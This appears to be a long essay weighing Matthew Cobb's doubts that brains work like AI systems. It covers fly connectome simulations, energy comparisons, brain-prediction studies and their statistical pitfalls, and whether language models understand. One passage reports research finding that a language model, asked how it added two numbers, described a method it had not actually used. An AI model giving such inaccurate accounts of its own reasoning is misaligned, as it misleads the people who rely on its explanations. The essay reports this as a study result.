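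The researchers gave the model no recordings of neural activity, then compared its predictions with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some cells in the fly's visual system respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Biologists knew the preferences of 32 cell types, and the typical prediction across 50 trained copies of the model was right for all 32. The copies also predicted which cells detect motion. Predicting both properties well required both the wiring and training on the task. With real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the model predicted the brightness preferences well but the direction of motion badly. Trained models given only which types of cell connect to which also did poorly.

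This result contrasts with the lobster's stomach, where the same wiring could do many different things. But the team had to add a hypothesis about what the circuit is for, namely that it detects motion. That is a small example of the theory that the physicist Roland Meyerott, quoted by Cobb, wrote in 1946 would need to accompany a wiring diagram. The 50 copies also differed in the behaviour of one type of cell, which responds to upward motion in real flies. The copies that got this right had an average error of 5.297 on the task, while those in which the cell preferred downward motion had 5.316. Task performance barely distinguishes the two groups, but a recording from that cell type does, and it also settles how two other types behave. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran similarly concluded from theoretical work that a connectome often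 leaves a network's activity undetermined, but that recordings from a few neurons can remove the ambiguity.

Sebastian Seung came closer to inferring function from a wiring diagram. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), he predicted from connections alone that six types of fly cell help the animal see shapes. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, report that recordings later confirmed the prediction for the three types called Dm3. This is probably the best evidence against Cobb's statement that a wiring diagram alone will explain virtually no part of behaviour. But Seung knew what to look for, because neuroscientists had been studying cells that respond to the orientation of lines since Hubel and Wiesel's work on cats. Even Kyllmann and Keesey, who are enthusiastic about connectomes, describe them as necessary but not sufficient.

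The most surprising result so far came from an untrained network. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned the connectome of a fly's brain and nerve cord into a simulation of 172,433 spiking neurons and connected it to a simulated body. The body walked around obstacles and reached 95% of the odour sources. When the researchers rewired the network at random, keeping the number and sign of each neuron's connections, the body reached 18%.

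Some of the simulation's behaviour came from the researchers' own rules, including one that turned the activity of the leg neurons into forward steps and let certain neurons in the brain steer. The simulation also got some responses wrong. An odour activated 68% of the cells in a region important for smell and learning, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. The neuron that triggers an escape jump failed to activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron, because the map lacks the electrical connection between the two that exists in the animal. Of 15 pathways with known functions, seven passed the tests the team had written down in advance.

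Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, explains how comparisons between real and shuffled wiring can put the shuffled version at a disadvantage. Modellers often adjust the unknown properties of the cells until the real wiring works, then use the same values for the shuffled version. In a model of how flies learn about odours, the real wiring beat one kind of shuffle by 9 percentage points, even when Liu tuned each version separately. When Liu allowed only values consistent with recordings from flies, the real wiring lost by 9 points. At the most realistic setting, the model with real wiring could not learn at all, so the fault lay in the model rather than the fly. Other claims held up in every test, including one that the layout of the fly's compass circuit matters for keeping track of its heading. Minnick and colleagues used one set of published values for both of their networks,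 so it is unclear how well the rewired network would have done with values tuned for it.

Training can hide the same problem. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) reports that a network with a fly's wiring learned to do sums such as 38 + 45. Flies have no known use for arithmetic, so a network's ability to learn a task is weak evidence that its connections evolved for that task.

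The fly work has weakened Cobb's pessimism about how soon maps would become useful, particularly for vision. It has weakened his principle much less, because the successful models all needed something besides the map, whether a task, a few recordings or a hypothesis from earlier physiology.

### Bodies, agents and evolution

Cobb also objects that thinking of the brain as a computer makes it seem passive. An essay published by the testing company TÜV SÜD calls the brain "an active organ, part of a body that interacts with the world", and says its evolutionary past shaped it. The essay appears to come from the book, because it contains a phrase that Henry Cowles's *Peak Brain* (2020), a review, quotes as Cobb's, and because its writer favours studying worms and maggots. Scientists often call the dependence of a brain's work on its body and surroundings embodiment.

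When Minnick and colleagues replayed the simulated fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached only 2% of the odour sources. The commands were the same as before, but they no longer depended on what the fly could smell as it moved.

Many AI systems now work in a loop of this kind. A software agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, and a robot can tighten its grip when an object starts to slip. Cobb's contrast fits a network that labels photographs much better than these systems. If embodiment means just acting and getting feedback, brains and AI now differ only in degree.

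Cobb's idea of embodiment includes both feedback and the brain's work of keeping its body alive, for instance by regulating temperature and blood pressure and working out whether the animal is hungry. A software agent has no body to maintain, and a robot's need to recharge its battery is only loosely comparable. Animals also go on learning as they act. Cobb told Quanta Magazine that one maggot differs from another because each has learned from its own environment. Robots can learn by trial and error too, but an agent built on a language model usually keeps the same weights while it works. It can save notes about what happened, which is a more limited kind of change.

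Evolution is harder for engineers to imitate. The essay argues that brains have been evolving for over 500 million years, so there is little reason to expect them to work like machines that people design. Cisek and Hayden (2022), in *Neuroscience needs evolution*, give the example of the human retina, whose light-sensitive cells face away from the light. These cells pointed outwards in a distant ancestor and ended up facing inwards when the tissue folded into a tube. Turning them round later would have disrupted the rest of the eye's development. In octopuses and their relatives, whose nervous systems develop differently, these cells face the light.

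No one could infer this difference just from knowing that both eyes form images. The example fits Cobb's warning against inferring how brains work from what artificial networks can do. But it doesn't prove that brains and networks compute differently, since two eyes built in different ways might still process an image similarly.

### Energy

Critics of the comparison between brains and AI often mention energy as well, but this argument comes from other scientists and not from Cobb. Ramaswamy pointed out to Quanta Magazine that a brain runs on about 20 watts, and said that a neural network could never do so. Taken literally this is wrong, because small networks run on phones. It is much more plausible for the largest models. Over 20 years, a brain uses

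$$20 \text{ watts} \times 175{,}000 \text{ hours} = 3.5 \text{ megawatt-hours}$$

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 310 gigawatt-hours. That is enough to run about 88,000 human brains for 20 years. The estimate depends partly on assumptions about how much more computing Grok 4 needed than xAI's previous model, but even if it is much too high, the training used far more energy than a brain uses in 20 years.

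For a single reply, though, a chatbot can use less energy than a human brain. Epoch AI estimates that a typical reply from a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in 108 seconds, and a person might need ten minutes to write the same reply.

The dispute is mostly about what to count as a brain's training. Leo Kozachkov, then at IBM Research, asked in Quanta Magazine whether it should include hundreds of millions of years of evolution or only one lifetime of learning, and wondered whether the comparison was "apples to oranges". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, included both when he spoke in New Delhi in February 2026. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman argues AI training is energy-efficient* reports him saying that training a human takes 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, plus the evolution of the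 hundred billion people who have ever lived. Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the remark, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*.

Even counting food, a person takes in only about 17 megawatt-hours over 20 years, at 2,000 kilocalories a day. Grok 4's training used as much energy as some 18,000 people would take in over that time. Counting human history changes the comparison much more, but language models learn from text that people wrote, so if the effort of learning "how to figure out science" is part of a human's training, it is part of the model's too. Altman has a better argument in the number of users, because engineers can copy a trained model and run it for millions of people, while every child has to learn from the beginning.

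These figures are weak evidence about whether the two systems work alike, because energy use depends heavily on the hardware. A faithful simulation of a human brain on today's chips would almost certainly need far more than 20 watts.

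## 2022 to 2026: what the success of language models shows about brains

Cobb finished *The Idea of the Brain* in 2019, three years before ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public. Most of his comments on them date from 2025, and he is firmer about what the models lack than about how they might help neuroscience.

### Cobb's remarks of 2025

In a Quanta Magazine article of 30 April 2025, Cobb said that AI systems "do not understand anything". He said that even a maggot has a kind of knowledge of the world that computers lack, and that nobody knows how to provide a machine with knowledge except by giving it a set of facts.

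Cobb was more tentative in his conversation with Eagleman, which came out on 25 August 2025. Eagleman asked how language models change the metaphors people use for the brain. Cobb wondered how they could help, since even Geoffrey Hinton says he doesn't know how they work. Eagleman replied that neuroscientists have the same problem with the brain, and Cobb agreed that these were "two completely inexplicable things".

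Eagleman still expected the next generation of scientists to picture the brain as a giant network that gives more weight to some inputs than to others. Cobb said this might be right, but that he wanted "a bit more meat on it". He pointed out that the idea goes back to the 1980s work that had excited Crick, and admitted that he might not follow research on the human brain closely enough to notice a change. He said that neuroscience lacks ideas. He accepted that language models might find some in its data, perhaps "without even telling us what the damn ideas are", and suggested that Eve Marder try the models on the lobster's stomach.

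### From success to mechanism

Cobb rejects the inference that because a network and a brain can both write a sentence or recognise a face, the brain must do it the way the network does. This inference fails whenever more than one method gives the same results. For example, someone adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 can do 99 additions, or can multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result. Both methods give 5,050, and they agree for every other sum of this type, so no list of answers can show which one the person used.

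*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, traced how one of the company's language models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another, working in parallel, found its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer described the method most people use on paper, which is to add the last digits first and carry the 1.

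Grid cells, an example from neuroscience, are neurons near a mammal's hippocampus that each fire at a set of places forming a regular grid across the floor. Several groups had reported that artificial networks develop similar units when they learn path integration, or tracking one's position from one's own movements. This seemed to explain why brains have grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested the claim by training networks with a wide range of settings. Almost none of the networks developed grid-like units, although almost all learned the task. The grids appeared only when the researchers carefully chose the outputs the network had to produce, and even then, Schaeffer and colleagues found, the units lacked key properties of real grid cells.

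So networks can perform path integration without the mechanism that animals appear to use. Grid cells may still play a part in path integration in animals, but the result shows how easily modellers can build a resemblance to brains into a network and then appear to discover it there.

A model's success at a task would be better evidence about how brains do it if the task had only a few possible solutions. Quanta Magazine reported in January 2026 that some researchers think vision and language models may be converging on a single way to represent the world as they grow more powerful. If that is right, brains may have converged on it too, but only measurements of brains can show whether they have.

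Finer details of behaviour, such as how long a task takes, can also narrow the possibilities. A person who adds 100 numbers one by one takes longer than a person who multiplies. De Varda and colleagues applied this idea to models that write out their reasoning, and found that the amount a model wrote predicted how long people took on seven kinds of task. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected that concluding from this that models and people reason alike assumes the correlation is causal. Hard problems slow down almost any method, so two systems can both take longer on them without having much else in common.

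### Predicting brain activity

A much better reply to Cobb is that artificial networks predict activity inside the brain, as well as its behaviour. Researchers present the same pictures or sentences to a network and to people in a scanner, and record the activity of both. They put the network's activity in a table $X$, with one row for each picture, and the brain's activity in a table $Y$. Then they look for a set of weights $W$ that turns one into the other:

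$$\min_W \; \|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the map less likely to fit noise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose two units have activities of 1 and 0 for one picture and 0 and 1 for another, and a point in the brain responds to these pictures with 3 and 1. Without a penalty, the weights are 3 and 1. If a new picture gives both units an activity of 0.5, the map predicts a response of 2. Researchers compare such predictions with recordings they left out of the fitting. The correlation between the two, which ranges from −1 to 1, is often called a brain score.

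The most cited study of this kind on language is *The neural architecture of language* (2021), by Schrimpf and colleagues. They tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. The best was GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. In one set, it accounted for 100% of the variation that was not noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the recordings better, which the team took as evidence that the brain understands language partly by prediction. Even models with random weights predicted the recordings surprisingly well.

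Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the same recordings and found a problem in how Schrimpf's team chose which data to leave out. In one experiment, people read short passages one sentence at a time. The team left out sentences at random, so the map could learn from other sentences in the same passage. Recordings made close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text.

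To measure the effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contains no language and represents only which recordings are close together. It matched or beat GPT-2 XL on all three sets. When they left out whole passages, its score necessarily fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero. They then asked how much of GPT-2 XL's remaining score simpler features could explain: a word's or sentence's position, the rate at which words arrived and, for the passages, a list of numbers representing each word's meaning regardless of context.

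| Recordings | People | Share of GPT-2 XL's success explained by closeness in time (random split) | Share explained by simple features (whole blocks left out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, passages | 10 | over 80% | over 85% |
| Electrodes, sentences | 5 | over 50% | over 80% |
| Brain scans, stories | 5 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

When whole blocks were left out, the link with next-word prediction disappeared among models that take context into account. Position and word rate alone explained more than 98% of the untrained GPT-2 XL's success. These results remove most of the 2021 paper's evidence that language models work like the brain's language areas.

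It doesn't remove all the evidence in the field. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found the random split in only one. Studies with longer stories and more data often find that models that are better at predicting the next word have higher brain scores. Activity at many of the electrodes also rises as a reader builds up the meaning of a sentence, so subtracting the effect of position may subtract some of the response to meaning. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* used a different set of checks and found the correlations only for models trained on human language, which would be odd if position and word rate fully explained them.

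Even a valid statistical method can mislead. Mariya Toneva's group found that models trained only on text predict activity in the auditory cortex, which responds to the sounds of speech. Toneva (2026) explains in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* that longer written words usually have more sounds. When the group removed information about word length from the models, they could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. Toneva says the group caught this only because neuroscientists already understand that region fairly well. The case illustrates Cobb's point well.

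The evidence from vision is stronger. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of the DINOv3 network from scratch to vary its size, training and pictures separately. They compared the networks with brain scans of eight people and magnetic recordings of four others. The magnetic recordings measure timing much more precisely than the scans.

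The largest network's score, averaged across the brain, rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards. At the best point in the brain it reached 0.45, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variation there. Size helped only a little, with a network of 1.1 billion weights scoring 0.107 and one of 21 million scoring 0.096. Training on 10 million ordinary photographs produced a more brain-like network than training on the same number of satellite or microscope images.

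The network's early layers best predicted the brain's first responses to a picture, and its later layers best predicted the later responses, with a correlation of 0.96. During training, the network came to resemble the brain's visual areas first. The areas it resembled last were mostly those that grow most between infancy and adulthood.

The sequence of layers in DINOv3's design did not produce this order alone, because the order was reversed before training. Something about learning from photographs makes the network more like a visual cortex, and anyone who dismisses the comparison completely has to explain why.

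A shared environment may account for much of the similarity. People and DINOv3 have both learned from scenes full of faces, streets and furniture. A linear map can show that two systems carry similar information without showing that they obtained it in the same way. Simulations in *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* produced high scores on a related measure for pairs of systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways. Raugel and colleagues also note that their recordings are too coarse to show fine neural mechanisms, and Cobb's claim is about those mechanisms.

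### New ideas or new tools

In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue that although brains and artificial networks have different circuits, learning rules and goals, both learn by adjusting an enormous number of connections over an enormous number of examples, without working out the rules that produced the examples. They think this lets both handle new cases that lie between familiar ones.

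Their main example is a network trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people's faces. A person knows about 5,000 faces. Hasson and colleagues predict that the same network would perform more like a person if engineers trained it on the faces of only 5,000 people. They also say that a network trained only on Western faces would be worse at telling East Asian faces apart, a bias that people show too.

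This idea about the brain has some of the "meat" Cobb asked for. If it is right, neuroscientists who look for simple rules in the cortex may be looking for something that isn't there. But Hasson and colleagues also compare this kind of learning with natural selection, which produces solutions without any understanding of the problem. An idea general enough to cover both doesn't explain much about how neurons work.

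They also deny that artificial networks are black boxes, because engineers choose the design, the learning rule and the goal, and can read every weight. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick disagrees. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," she told The Brown Daily Herald in *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). Her view is closer to Cobb's, and to Sutherland's argument that a perfect simulation would not be an explanation. But even if artificial networks are black boxes, researchers can read them, which allows experiments like the one in which Toneva's group removed word length.

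Toneva proposes to treat AI models the way biologists treat mice or fruit flies, as complicated systems that are convenient for experiments even though nobody designed them to test a theory. Her group also trains language models further on brain recordings. These models can then predict the brain activity of new people listening to new stories, and she hopes that analyzing the models' inner workings will suggest hypotheses about the auditory cortex.

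Other groups train networks mainly on brain data. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on models of human or mouse brains. Meta released one in March, and its *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes the model as a way to predict responses to almost any sight or sound and to test theories without human subjects. Neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will explain anything and whether an explanation would also have to include the body.

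One possible new idea comes from models that are trained on recordings from several animals at once and can then predict neural activity that wasn't in their training data. According to The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work*, their success suggests that neural activity has "characters" and "grammatical rules" common to different brains. So far this is closer to a metaphor than a theory, because nobody has yet specified the rules.

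Renato Duarte's analysis of citations, in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), fits Cobb's impression fairly well. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, while AI mostly takes classical concepts from neuroscience. But the tools are changing neuroscientists' work quickly. The Transmitter reports that a neuroscientist using AI agents that write code can specify a model in hours instead of months.

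### Understanding

Cobb's claim that AI systems "do not understand anything" needs a different kind of support, and his own argument makes it harder to defend. If a machine can succeed without working like a brain, then being unlike a brain doesn't prove that it lacks understanding. He can fairly reply that success doesn't prove understanding either, because some other mechanism might produce the same answers. But that reply leaves open whether these systems understand, so it doesn't support his claim that they don't.

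On the podcast, Cobb supported this answer with a mistake made by GPT-5, which had just come out. He said that it kept answering that "blueberry" has three b's, even with the explanation that one of them counted twice. Language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so they can't directly count the letters in a word. The mistake shows that a model can produce a fluent defense of a false answer, but it is little evidence about the model's knowledge of blueberries. The example is also dated, because OpenAI has since released stronger models.

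Recent results in mathematics are hard for Cobb to explain. Quanta Magazine, reporting his view, said AI systems learn mainly by recognising patterns in their training data. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, The Decoder reported that month. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Because the construction was new, the model could not have copied it. Mathematicians can also read these proofs, which counts against Cobb's suggestion that AI might find ideas it cannot communicate to anyone.

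When Eagleman raised the models' abilities, Cobb answered that any machine lets people do things they can't do themselves, and that his computer draws a straighter line than he can by hand. But programmers decide in advance how a drawing program will draw a line, whereas nobody at OpenAI had worked out the proof for the model to follow.

Behaviour alone can't show whether language models understand, so the better evidence comes from inside them. The Anthropic researchers who studied addition also asked their model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model was using the fact that Dallas is in Texas to find the capital, which is at least part of what people mean by understanding.

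Other experiments have found that models represent less than their answers suggest. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted it to calculate the forces on the planets, its results did not follow Newton's law of gravity. So a model can have a usable representation of one subject but only make good predictions about another, and no single answer to whether AI understands will be right for both.

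Cobb's maggot example suggests a stricter standard, by which an animal knows the world because it has lived in it. There is a little evidence that text leaves out some knowledge of this kind. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* looked for parts of stories where GPT-2 XL predicted readers' and listeners' brain activity badly, and found that they mainly involved physical common sense and social and emotional intelligence. But further training on material about those themes improved the model's predictions, even though it still had no body.

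By the maggot's standard, a language model that has only read about the world knows nothing of it, even if it can prove theorems, while a robot that learns by bumping into things might know a little. Cobb asserts this standard in these interviews without arguing for it. The differences in wiring and chemistry don't establish it, though someone could defend it in another way.
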